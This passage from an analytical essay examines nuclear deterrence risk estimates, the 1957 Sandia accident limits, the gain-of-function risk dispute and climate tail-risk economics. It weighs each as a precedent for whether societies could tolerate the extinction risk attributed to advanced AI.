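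American records from 1977 to 1983 show 43 to 255 minor alarms a year, and either zero or two serious ones. There is almost no data on whether a leader would launch in response to one. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one false alarm that had led a leader to consider an immediate nuclear response, which occurred when Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket in 1995. They assumed at first that every launch probability from zero to one was equally likely, then adjusted for that one case, in which nobody launched. This gives an average probability of one in three, which depends heavily on the starting assumption.

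Their model gives a mean of 2% a year and a median of 0.9%, with 90% of results between 0.02% and 7%. If leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the median falls to 0.3%. Barrett and colleagues warn that some of their inputs are probably too high, but also that the model leaves out many ways the systems could fail.

Surveys of experts mostly give lower figures. Williams and colleagues asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5% among the experts, 1% among the superforecasters and 10% in a sample of the American public. In an earlier survey, organised by Senator Richard Lugar in 2005, the median estimate for a nuclear attack within ten years was 20%, but a single bomb set off by terrorists counted as an attack.

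The war in Ukraine prompted new estimates of nuclear risk. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) compared the danger before the war to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the danger during the war to playing it every year. *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* gives a forecast of only a 0.35% chance that a full-scale nuclear war would begin in 2022.

| Estimate | Event | Chance per year | Chance over 80 years |
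|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman, Cuban crises only | Full-scale nuclear war | 0.02–0.5% | 2–33% |
| Hellman, all causes | Major nuclear war | about 1% | 55% |
| Barrett and colleagues, median | US-Russian war by mistake | 0.9% | 51% |
| Public, 2024 (Williams and colleagues) | At least 10 million deaths | 0.53% | 34% |
| Experts, 2024 (Williams and colleagues) | At least 10 million deaths | 0.26% | 19% |
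| Superforecasters, 2024 (Williams and colleagues) | At least 10 million deaths | 0.05% | 4% |

Even the superforecasters' estimate is 50 times the British upper level for a nuclear-site accident that kills 100 people or more.

### What eighty years without a nuclear war rules out

Defenders of deterrence often point to its record. Hellman sums up their view as a belief that nuclear weapons have kept the peace and that nobody should "mess with success". But a long peace is weaker evidence than it seems. With a hazard rate of 1% a year, the chance of 80 years without a war is

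(1 − 0.01)^80 ≈ 0.45

With that much risk, the chance of having avoided nuclear war would therefore be almost 50%. With the superforecasters' 0.05%, it would be 96%. The peaceful record is evidence for the lower rate, but it is only about twice as likely under that rate as under the higher one.

At 95% confidence, 80 years without nuclear war rule out only rates above about 3.7% a year. Barrett and colleagues counted just the 37 years in which the warning systems they studied had been in use, so they could rule out only rates above 8%. The record therefore excludes a rate of 10% a year but is compatible with every figure in the table.

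Near misses can provide more information, as Hellman illustrates with the supersonic airliner Concorde. It had no fatal crashes before July 2000, but its tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of these failures had punctured a fuel tank. The July 2000 crash began in the same way. The false alarms and the submarine incident may be similar warnings, though a defender of deterrence can answer that each time someone stopped events from escalating.

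### From nuclear war to extinction

Hellman's estimate of the risk of nuclear war, 1% a year, is almost the same as the 1.05% that corresponds to Hubinger's estimate of the risk that AI kills every human. But ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. The worst effects would probably come from smoke that blocked sunlight and ruined harvests for years. One study they cite estimates that more than five billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, but another group of modellers expects less smoke and milder effects.

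Estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war are far lower than those for war itself. Among the estimates Aird (2020) lists, the median answer at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes was a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, and Toby Ord's was a 1 in 1,000 chance of existential catastrophe by 2120. Ord's figure is about 0.001% a year, roughly a thousandth of Hubinger's. If Hellman is right about the chance of war, Ord's estimate implies that only about one nuclear war in 600 would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Living with nuclear weapons therefore does not show that people would tolerate a 1% yearly risk of extinction.

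The two risks are much closer in expected deaths. A 1% yearly chance of a war that kills five billion people amounts to 50 million expected deaths a year, compared with 84 million for Hubinger's estimate. The nuclear comparison therefore remains largely persuasive on a person-affecting view.

The same calculation suggests that deterrence isn't worth the risk if Hellman's rate is right. The Second World War killed about 10 million people a year, and deterrence would have to prevent five times that many deaths every year to justify itself. At the superforecasters' rate, deterrence would only have to prevent one war on the scale of the Second World War every 24 years, even if every such nuclear war killed five billion people. A supporter of deterrence could believe that, but would then be accepting a risk of 0.05% a year, far less than 1%.

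### The 1957 report on accidental detonation

Officials once wrote down how much nuclear risk they thought the country could accept, though only for accidents with single weapons. *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957), often called the Sandia report, was a secret report by the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, a military agency based at Sandia Base in New Mexico. The report used limits from a 1955 Army study.

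The Army's analysts had examined major American disasters of the previous 50 years. For each, they worked out the size of nuclear explosion that would have killed as many people or destroyed as much property. They plotted how often disasters of each size had occurred, and reasoned that since the nation had survived these, it could survive nuclear accidents at a similar rate. They proposed accepting roughly that rate in wartime and about a tenth of it in peacetime. In peacetime they would accept an accidental explosion of more than 10 megatons once in 100,000 years, and one of 10 to 100 kilotons, a range that includes the Hiroshima bomb, once in 500 years.

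The 1957 report converts these rates into a limit for each weapon:

chance per weapon = accepted accidents per year × years in the stockpile / number of weapons

The declassified copy omits the number of weapons. If the United States had 1,000 of the largest bombs and kept each for ten years, the limit would be 0.00001 × 10 / 1,000, or 1 in 10 million per weapon. The report recommends the same figure as a design goal for all weapons, covering every cause from faulty parts to sabotage. Its analysts guessed that human error would cause about ten times as many accidents as faulty parts.

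They allowed an exception if meeting the goal would make a weapon unusable. For weapons above 10 kilotons that were ready for use, the limit could rise to 1 in 50,000, which is 200 times looser. They reasoned that a country that wants to be able to retaliate has to accept some risk.

The analysts also saw a weakness in their comparison. They wrote that people tend to regard earthquakes and floods as tragic but unavoidable, whereas after a nuclear accident the public would probably blame "irresponsible" soldiers and scientists and might force cuts to weapons programmes. The same objection applies to using asteroids as a benchmark for AI risk, because people may accept deaths from natural causes that they would not forgive a company for causing.

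In *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, Hellman extends the method to nuclear war without endorsing it. Natural disasters kill about 500 Americans a year. If a full-scale war would kill 100 million, keeping expected deaths at 500 a year requires a risk of war no higher than 1 in 200,000 a year. Hellman estimates the risk at 1% a year, which is 2,000 times that limit. The original report set its peacetime limits at a tenth of the disaster rate, so its limit for the largest bombs implies that a single explosion would kill 5 million people. Hellman calculated a less plausible 50 million because he left out this tenfold margin, and he suspected sloppy work in the report as a result. With the same margin, the limit for a full-scale war would be 1 in 2 million a year.

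The method can also produce a limit for AI. The annual probability of an event that killed all 340 million Americans could be at most 1 in 680,000, or 1 in 6.8 million with the tenfold margin. The stricter limit is about 15 times higher than Russell's, but Hubinger's estimate is roughly 70,000 times higher than that stricter limit.

The 1957 report is better evidence of what a few officials thought than of what the country accepted. According to a note at its front, the agency was circulating it to stimulate ideas and had not approved its conclusions. The public wasn't allowed to read the limits, so it could not object to them, and the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained the report only through a freedom of information request. The limits also covered only accidents and left out the much larger danger that deterrence would fail. RAND, an American research organisation, found no sign that the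 United States consistently used any method to assess the risk of a war started by mistake. Governments knew the danger was serious but did not systematically work out how large it was, so it is a stretch to say that they "knowingly" accepted a risk of 1% a year.

### Tolerance or entrapment

Citizens knew even less than their governments. In 1962 members of Congress and journalists demanded an invasion of Cuba, unaware that Soviet troops there had nuclear weapons. Americans learned about those weapons only in 1992, and about the submarine's nuclear torpedo only in 2002. Ignorance only partly explains why people accept the risk, though, because the public's median estimate of the danger is twice the experts'. Many people believe that a nuclear war is likely and carry on as usual, perhaps because one voter can do almost nothing about it.

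People outside the nuclear states had no say in whether to accept this risk. A war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people, more than the two countries' combined population, according to a study cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins. Many governments have formally rejected the risk. In 2017, 122 states voted at the United Nations to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of the nuclear-armed states has joined it.

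No state can escape the danger by itself. South Africa dismantled its few bombs around 1990, but a large nuclear war in the northern hemisphere could still ruin its harvests. If the United States or Russia disarmed alone, it would still face the other's missiles but be unable to retaliate. Each may therefore keep its weapons even if it would prefer a world where nobody had any.

Many people have also tried to reduce the risk, which they would have had little reason to do if they had accepted it. About a million protesters gathered in New York in June 1982 to demand an end to the arms race. Engineers fitted weapons with coded locks to prevent unauthorised use. Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link after the Cuban missile crisis and later agreed to large cuts. The world total fell from more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,500.

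But entrapment does not explain why governments neglect measures that would not weaken deterrence. Barrett and colleagues estimate that if either country credibly kept its missile submarines far from the other's coast, giving leaders more time to check an alarm, the median risk of war by mistake would fall from 0.9% to 0.5% a year, or to 0.3% if both did so. Proving where submarines are is difficult, which may explain some of the delay. But a state can review its own safeguards against accidental use without anyone else's agreement. The experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues thought that such reviews in every nuclear-armed state would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20%, yet gave them only a 15% chance. They expected a package of six measures, including the reviews and a secure crisis network for leaders, to halve the risk. Governments may be unable to escape most of the danger, but they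 tolerate some of it through neglect or because other goals matter more to them.

Domestic politics can be one of those goals. On the first day of the Cuban crisis, Defense Secretary McNamara told colleagues that he didn't think the missiles were a military problem but a "domestic, political problem". Kennedy said it made no difference whether a missile came from the Soviet Union or from 90 miles away. Both men still joined a confrontation that Kennedy thought had at least a one in three chance of ending in war. If this was acceptance, it came from a small group of politicians under pressure to look firm, and the public's security was only part of what they hoped to gain.

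Arms control has since weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins list the loss of such treaties among the reasons for concern that the risk remains high. The expiry could mean that both governments are comfortable with the danger, or that each feared being bound by limits its rivals would not respect. It is weak evidence of what citizens accept, since they did not vote on it.

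### The parallel with AI competition

AI developers can reply that they are trapped too, since chief executives such as Amodei say they would stop only if everyone else did. If rivalry excuses governments for keeping nuclear weapons, it seems to excuse companies for building dangerous AI. But excusing a company doesn't make the risk acceptable to everyone else. The reply also weakens the original argument, since people who cannot stop alone have not shown that they find the danger tolerable.

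The two traps also differ. Keeping nuclear weapons gives a country some protection because its rival fears retaliation, but building an uncontrollable superintelligence does not protect a company from another company's, and it adds a second way for everyone to die. Racing makes sense only for a company that expects its own system to be safer than its rival's, or that thinks the danger is small. To disarm, nuclear states have to dismantle existing weapons, and a state that secretly kept a few could threaten the others. Nobody has yet built the superintelligence that worries Hubinger, so developers could avoid that danger by agreeing not to build it.

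Such an agreement might be harder to check than an arms treaty, since inspectors can count missile silos more easily than they can tell what a data centre is being used to train. But although neither superpower could safely disarm alone in the 1980s, the number of warheads has since fallen by more than four-fifths, partly through treaties and partly because the Cold War ended.

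## What continued pathogen enhancement research implies

In pathogen enhancement, often called gain-of-function research, scientists alter a virus or other pathogen in ways that may make it more transmissible or more deadly. If an altered virus infected a laboratory worker and spread, it could start a pandemic that killed millions. The US government and the European Union have both funded such work. Governments that fund this research have less of an excuse than nuclear-armed states, which can say that their rivals leave them no choice, because they can stop most of the work by withholding grants. A defender of AI development can therefore argue that societies already accept some chance of a worldwide disaster in return for knowledge that may save lives.

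The best-known experiments were on H5N1 bird flu, which had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread between people. Two laboratories made versions that spread more easily among mammals. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* explains that they were looking for genetic warning signs that health agencies could watch for in wild viruses. Supporters also hope such research will help scientists design vaccines and predict how viruses evolve, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Flu pandemics have arisen naturally about once every 30 years over the past century, and research that prevented even one could save millions of lives.

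### From laboratory accidents to expected deaths

To infer a tolerance from this research, one needs to know how large the risk is. Analysts usually multiply three numbers:

expected deaths = chance of a laboratory infection × chance that it starts a pandemic × deaths in the pandemic

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the pandemic risk from research on flu viruses altered to spread between people. American records showed four infections in high-containment laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. A simulation put the chance that one infected worker would start an uncontrolled outbreak at 10 to 20%, and simpler models gave 5 to 60%. Multiplying 0.2% by the wider range gives a 0.01 to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. Past flu pandemics infected 24 to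 38% of the world's population, and Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that between 1% and 60% of those infected would die.

They estimate 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths for each year that one laboratory does this work. They put the smallest pandemic at 2 million deaths, which looks like a mistake. If 24% of seven billion people caught the virus and 1% of them died, the toll would be about 17 million, and only a toll of about that size yields 2,000 expected deaths.

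A second set of records, from a federal research institute, showed three infections in 634,500 working hours, or about one per 100 years of full-time work. Using these records raises the estimate to between 10,000 and more than 10 million expected deaths a year for each full-time worker.

Lipsitch and Inglesby invited others to correct their numbers. They noted that laboratories doing this work often have extra safeguards, and that an altered virus might spread poorly among people or kill fewer than 1% of those it infects. But the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other containment levels, which makes the infection rate look lower than it was. Some countries also have weaker safety standards than the United States.

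### A reply from inside the field

Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam had run one of the H5N1 experiments, started from the same American records. Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, adjusted them step by step for the precautions in his own laboratory:

- None of the recorded infections involved a virus, so he put the chance of infection below 1 in 70,000 per worker per year.
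- He assumed that airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs cut this at least tenfold.
- He counted on vaccination to prevent 65% of the remaining infections, and on prompt antiviral treatment to prevent 80% of the rest. For a team of ten, that leaves less than one infection in a million years.
- He divided the 5 to 60% chance of onward spread by 100, because a vaccinated and treated worker would shed less virus. He divided it by 100 again for quarantine, and by 2 because the virus had adapted to ferrets, the animals used in the experiments.

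Fouchier concluded that an infection would spread beyond the laboratory far less often than once every 33 billion years, a risk he called negligible. He put the chance of a pandemic about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby did, because his estimate was 2,000 times lower for the chance of infection and 20,000 times lower for the chance of spread. He also thought their estimated death tolls were unrealistic but gave no figure of his own.

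In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby rejected most of these adjustments. Seeing no viral infections in N laboratory-years rules out only rates above 3/N, and N should count only high-containment laboratories that handle viruses. Workers in such laboratories in several other countries had caught viruses. Many of the workers in the American records already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so Fouchier had partly counted those protections twice. Lipsitch and Inglesby called the tenfold reduction and the hundredfold reduction for quarantine arbitrary. They estimated from clinical data that vaccines and antivirals together make an infected person five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times.

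They also pointed to three recent accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), in which staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory believing it was harmless. Anyone infected at its destination would probably have had no special vaccine and no reason to quarantine.

The most damaging objection is that infections can go unnoticed, because several of Fouchier's safeguards depend on someone noticing the exposure. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, quarantine can't reduce the risk by more than a factor of ten, however well it works. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg found the same weakness in arguments that particle colliders are safe, where a tiny probability holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Fouchier's figure of 33 billion years is therefore not a credible estimate of the whole risk, though he is right that the average accident rate may overstate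 the danger in an unusually careful laboratory.

Fouchier's remark about ferrets raises a further difficulty, because if a virus that spreads among ferrets is unlikely to spread among people, the experiments are safer but also less useful as a warning about natural pandemics. Lipsitch and Inglesby recalled that he had once described his virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". He defends the usefulness of animal experiments by arguing that they can still teach scientists how airborne spread works in general.

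### The Gryphon study

By then the US government had paused funding for the disputed experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, commissioned an independent assessment from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific. The firm presented the assessment, which was 1,021 pages long according to Undark, to the government's biosecurity advisory board in January 2016 (board minutes, NSABB 2016).

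Gryphon's analysts also had little data, since they knew of no infections over 20 years in about 100 laboratories, most of them working on seasonal flu. *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015) quotes their assumption that three infections had gone unreported. On that guess, the 100 laboratories together would start a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years.

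Klotz, who works at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation and is a critic of the research, used Gryphon's numbers to estimate the risk from a dangerous bird flu virus altered to spread through the air. Laboratories handling such a virus would take more care, so Klotz multiplied the infection rate by 0.03. Gryphon gave each infection a 0.4% chance of starting a pandemic, and Klotz assumed a pandemic would kill 90 million people. This gives about 16 expected deaths per laboratory per year. Klotz thought the true figure could be 50 times higher, because Gryphon assumed an infection must cause a local outbreak before it can cause a pandemic.

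| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Klotz, from Gryphon's figures | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection, per laboratory-year | 1 in 500 | 1 in 22,000 | below 1 in 1 million |
| Chance that it starts a pandemic | 5–60% | 0.4% | below 0.00025–0.003% |
| Deaths in the pandemic | 17 million to 1.4 billion | 90 million | no figure |
| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | 2,000 to 1.4 million | 16 | below 0.05, even with 1.4 billion deaths |

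Most of the disagreement is about the first two rows. Accident records help with the first, but they come from ordinary laboratories, and nobody has measured how much the extra precautions help. The second depends on models of an outbreak that has not happened.

Klotz objected that no ethics board would approve a medical study expected to kill 16 people a year. Kent used similar reasoning against a collider with 120 expected deaths. But officials who funded the research did not necessarily accept 16 deaths a year, let alone 1.4 million. If they believed Fouchier, they thought they were accepting almost no risk. People's choices show how much risk they tolerate only if we know how large they thought the risk was, and the published estimates differ by a factor of millions.

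How this research compares with AI also depends on which estimate is right. Klotz expected about ten laboratories to do this kind of work. By Klotz's estimate, they would cause about 160 expected deaths a year, which is twice Russell's limit for AI but far below the 84 million that Hubinger's estimate for AI implies. At 1.4 million each, the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range per laboratory, the total would be 14 million a year, a sixth of Hubinger's figure. At the top of their range per worker, one full-time worker in each laboratory would bring the total above 100 million, which is more than Hubinger's figure.

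### Benefits and safer alternatives

Pathogen enhancement research is worth its risk only if it prevents more deaths than it causes. This holds even if the next pandemic is far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory, as Fouchier argued and as is probably true. The chance of a natural flu pandemic is about 3.3% a year. By Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, ten laboratories would add 0.1 to 1 percentage points a year. If laboratory and natural pandemics were equally deadly, the research would have to prevent between 3% and 30% of natural ones to save as many lives as it took. By Klotz's figures, it would have to prevent only about one in 18,000.

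Nobody has shown that pathogen enhancement research prevents pandemics. The CDC sent teams to Cambodia after finding genetic changes there that the experiments had flagged, but Lipsitch and Inglesby saw no evidence that such warnings had improved decisions, since no one had ever identified a pandemic flu strain in advance. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that the research had advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people and spread, but found no broad agreement on how far it had led directly to vaccines.

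Lipsitch and Inglesby also thought supporters should count only the benefits that the dangerous experiments offer beyond the alternatives, since the same money could pay for other flu research, surveillance or better vaccines. They accepted that enhancement research might bring unforeseen benefits, but thought that whatever replaced it might too. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, based a similar rule on the Nuremberg Code, the statement of research ethics written after the Second World War. Under their reading, an experiment that endangers life must offer benefits that outweigh the risk and that scientists cannot get by safer means.

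### What the United States allowed

In early 2012 flu scientists voluntarily stopped the H5N1 experiments for what was meant to be 60 days, and this first pause lasted more than eight months. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for work expected to make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. That pause affected 18 of the more than 250 NIH projects on those viruses.

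NIH lifted the funding pause in December 2017 and added an extra review for risky proposals, as The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reports. A broader oversight policy followed in 2024. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research. NIH's notice, which the University of Maine reproduces, ended support for such projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight and suspended the rest. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, 40 projects remained suspended in September 2026, about half on tuberculosis.

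The current policy (United States Government, 2026), issued on 20 July, forbids federal funding for research that is likely enough to produce any of seven outcomes, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily, and that could seriously harm society. An independent board must review borderline proposals, and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (NIH, 2026), NIH's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition. The policy does not ban privately funded work or purely computational research that involves no foreign entity of concern.

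The board was due by 18 October and guidance for research institutions by 17 November. The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have put both in place. In September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the flagged research as paused.

Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter rules, worried that officials could apply this policy too loosely or too strictly. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thought it would discourage all infectious-disease research. The American Society for Microbiology warned that a broad ban would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. They complained partly because the policy is vague. The government counts an outcome as possible if experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", but gives no percentage. It also describes some research as unacceptable in any circumstance but asks researchers, in a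 footnote, to weigh possible medical benefits.

The years from December 2017 to May 2025 are the best evidence that the government accepted this risk. Officials had stopped the work, commissioned a study of its dangers and then resumed funding case by case. Their decision was closer to informed acceptance than anything in the history of nuclear weapons, because governments kept their arsenals without systematically estimating the danger. But the officials never published a probability they considered acceptable, and they attached conditions to every project. The public did not vote on the decision, and people in other countries, who would also have died in a pandemic, had no say in it.

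American officials seem to have accepted the risk provisionally for more than seven years and then changed their minds. The pauses do not prove that the government had never accepted it, since a new administration can reverse a decision that its predecessor made sincerely. The long dispute over whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory had also made the danger more prominent.

### How far the parallel with AI goes

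In both pathogen enhancement research and AI development, a few laboratories impose a risk on the whole world. Lipsitch and Inglesby complained that a country usually learns about dangerous experiments abroad only when a journal publishes them. The benefits of both fields are also hard to measure, because nobody can say which discoveries would have been made another way.

However, insiders in the two fields tend to disagree with outsiders in opposite directions. In virology, a scientist who ran the experiments gave by far the lowest risk estimate, while some of the highest estimates in AI come from people who work for the developers, such as Hubinger. Researchers who want to continue their work have a reason to see little danger, so this bias does not explain Hubinger's figure, although critics suspect AI companies of exaggerating the risk for other reasons.

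Pathogen researchers have accident records, but Fouchier and his critics remained far from agreement because they disagreed mainly about how well untested safeguards would work. AI developers face the same question, and they have no comparable records of loss of control from which to measure an accident rate.

A laboratory pandemic would also be very unlikely to kill everyone. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) weighs the benefits of faster science against the danger that it helps people engineer deadly viruses. In Clancy's model, science is worth accelerating if the new dangers add less than about 0.15% a year to the death rate and cannot end civilisation. Hubinger's 1.05% is seven times that, though AI might bring larger benefits than ordinary science. If extinction is possible, the answer depends heavily on how much one values the distant future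 and whose forecasts one believes. Clancy estimates that specialists put the yearly extinction risk 140 times higher than superforecasters do.

Stopping research sacrifices much less in virology than it would in frontier AI. The 2014 pause did not affect more than nine in ten of the relevant NIH projects, and the scientists it did affect could turn to other work on infectious disease. Even so, the 2025 suspensions had drawbacks, since some of the suspended projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and others concerned antibodies. A halt to frontier AI would threaten the main business of several very large companies, and might delay benefits that no safer research could replace. A government's willingness to give up a small area of virology therefore does not show that it would, or should, give up something as valuable as frontier AI.

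The US government's earlier willingness to fund pathogen enhancement research gives little support for accepting the risks of AI. Before officials resumed the funding in 2017, they had paused it and asked an outside firm to estimate the danger. An AI company that cites them as a precedent would have to explain why it should keep building more capable systems without an equivalent study.

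## Climate targets that allow a chance of failure

Climate policy appears to offer a precedent for accepting a stated chance of failure. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, almost every government promised to hold global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels. Yet the emission cuts that experts describe as meeting this limit may have only about a two-thirds chance of success. A defender of AI development can argue that if governments plan around a one-in-three chance of failure, a 10% risk from AI is within the range that societies accept.

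### From one emissions path to a spread of outcomes

The two-thirds figure comes from the IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate science. For its Sixth Assessment, the panel sorted 1,202 modelled paths of future emissions by how much warming each would probably cause. Analysts ran each path through a simplified climate model many times, varying the properties of the climate that scientists are unsure about. If warming stayed below 2°C in more than 67% of the runs, the panel classed the path as limiting warming to 2°C.

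The most important of these uncertain properties is climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Wagner and Zeckhauser (2018) note in *Deep and persistent climate uncertainty* that the "likely" range had stood at 1.5 to 4.5°C for almost four decades, and that the IPCC uses "likely" for a probability above 66%. In 2021 the panel narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C and a 90% chance that it lies between 2 and 5°C.

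If S is the climate sensitivity and C the concentration of carbon dioxide, the eventual warming is roughly

warming = S × ln(C / 280) / ln(2)

where 280 parts per million is the pre-industrial concentration. The table applies this to 450 parts per million, a little above today's level, and to 700.

| Climate sensitivity | Eventual warming at 450 ppm | Eventual warming at 700 ppm |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 1.4°C | 2.6°C |
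| 2.5°C | 1.7°C | 3.3°C |
| 3°C | 2.1°C | 4.0°C |
| 4°C | 2.7°C | 5.3°C |
| 5°C | 3.4°C | 6.6°C |

Even if governments controlled emissions perfectly, they could choose only the odds of reaching a given temperature. The next table gives these odds for a typical emissions path in several of the IPCC's classes.

| Class of path | Chance of exceeding 2°C | Chance of exceeding 3°C |
|---|---|---|
| Limits warming to 2°C (above 67%) | 24% | 1% |
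| Limits warming to 2°C (above 50%) | 41% | 2% |
| Limits warming to 2.5°C (above 50%) | 63% | 9% |
| Limits warming to 3°C (above 50%) | 92% | 29% |
| Limits warming to 4°C (above 50%) | about 100% | 78% |

Since 67% is a minimum, a typical path in the top row has about a one in four chance of exceeding 2°C and almost no chance of reaching 3°C. Governments that followed such a path would be accepting very little risk of extreme warming. The argument that they tolerate a dangerous chance of it therefore has to be based on their actions rather than on the target.

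### The chance of extreme warming

The best-known estimate of that tail comes from the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman. According to the Cato Institute's review of their 2015 book, *Climate Shock*, they put the chance of warming by more than 11°F (about 6°C) at 11% if carbon dioxide reached 700 parts per million. Under the formula above, that much warming would require a climate sensitivity above about 4.5°C.

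The IPCC's narrower range changes their result less than one might expect. A lognormal curve (a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail) fitted to a median sensitivity of 3°C and a 5% chance of more than 5°C still gives about a 9% chance of exceeding 6°C at 700 parts per million. But that concentration now looks less likely. What We Owe the Future's *Climate Change Longtermism* (2023) reports that current policy once seemed to imply 4°C of warming, but that the most likely figure had fallen to around 2.7°C. The IPCC scenario closest to that outlook ends the century at about 600 parts per million, and the same curve then gives roughly a 3% chance of eventually passing 6°C.

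The latest official outlook, which the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) reported in October 2026, is similar, with current policies leading to 2.8°C of warming by 2100. Warming would still reach 2.6°C if countries delivered their latest pledges in full, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). In the most optimistic case, countries also meet their long-term net-zero targets and warming reaches 2.1°C. Joeri Rogelj, a climate scientist who contributed to the report, wrote that current policies keep warming "below 2.8°C" (Rogelj, 2026).

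In earlier editions, UNEP gave its warming figures as levels that warming had a 66% chance of staying below. If it has done so again, there is up to a one-in-three chance that warming will exceed 2.8°C.

In its strongest form, the argument is that governments have known for years that their policies carry a few per cent chance of a climate no human has ever lived in, and still pursue them because fossil fuels are useful. On this view, people who expect AI to be even more useful should be free to accept similar odds.

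### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman himself drew nearly the opposite lesson in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), arguing that a small chance of ruin can outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit calculation. He called the central result the "dismal theorem".

Suppose economists want to know how much consumption people should give up now to secure a little more in the future. If they knew how widely future living standards could vary, and the variation followed a bell curve, a total collapse would be so improbable that leaving it out would barely change the answer. But they have to estimate the width of the curve from limited data, and the true curve may be much wider than they estimate. Averaging over the possible widths produces a fat tail, in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. The harm from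 each further loss also rises steeply as consumption approaches zero. Weitzman showed that the harm rises faster than the probability falls, however much data economists collect, so the amount worth giving up has no limit.

To get a finite answer, he set a floor under consumption, based on how much people would pay to reduce the chance of ruin. Let q be the probability of ruin, and V the value of avoiding it, as a multiple of yearly consumption. With a standard level of risk aversion, his equations imply that the share of a year's consumption worth giving up to remove the risk is

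Vq / (1 + Vq)

In Weitzman's example, q is 0.5% and V is 1,000, which gives a share of 83%. If V is 100, roughly the multiple that economists use for an individual life, the share falls to 33%. The result depends heavily on V, and nobody knows what V should be for a whole civilisation.

Weitzman assumed a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming within about two centuries and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, estimates he called "unbelievably crude". He started from 22 studies of climate sensitivity, the warming caused by doubling carbon dioxide. On average, they gave a 5% chance of a value above 7°C. He then allowed for greenhouse gases escaping from thawing soils. Without any feedback, doubling carbon dioxide would cause 1.2°C of warming. With feedback of strength g, the warming becomes 1.2 / (1 − g), so a sensitivity of 7°C corresponds to g of about 0.83. Adding 0.067 to g for the escaping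 gases raises the warming to about 11.5°C.

### Nordhaus's objection

The economist William Nordhaus thought Weitzman's theorem needed very strong assumptions, including that losing all consumption is infinitely bad. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines an asteroid that society could deflect for $10 trillion. On Weitzman's assumption, society should pay even if the chance of an impact were one in a number written as 1 followed by a million zeros. Nordhaus thinks real societies tolerate a tiny chance of extinction when preventing it would be ruinously expensive.

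The theorem also requires a very fat tail. Nordhaus examined falls in output across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and found that the frequency of declines dropped too quickly with severity for the theorem to apply at normal levels of risk aversion. He used 400,000 years of ice-core data to argue that climate sensitivity is almost certainly below about 12°C, which removes the infinite tail. He also criticized Weitzman's 5% and 1% figures, because averaging the extreme values from separate studies gives a small, imprecise study as much weight as a large, precise one. Finally, the theorem doesn't include a policy choice, so a government can't use an infinite expected loss to decide what to do if no available policy would prevent the worst outcomes.

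Weitzman had anticipated part of Nordhaus's criticism. He granted that anyone can remove the infinity by limiting the damage, but the answer then depends on where they set the limit. The criticism does not refute his more modest claim that economists who leave the tail out of a calculation should have to explain why. Nordhaus agreed that tail events are sometimes extremely important.

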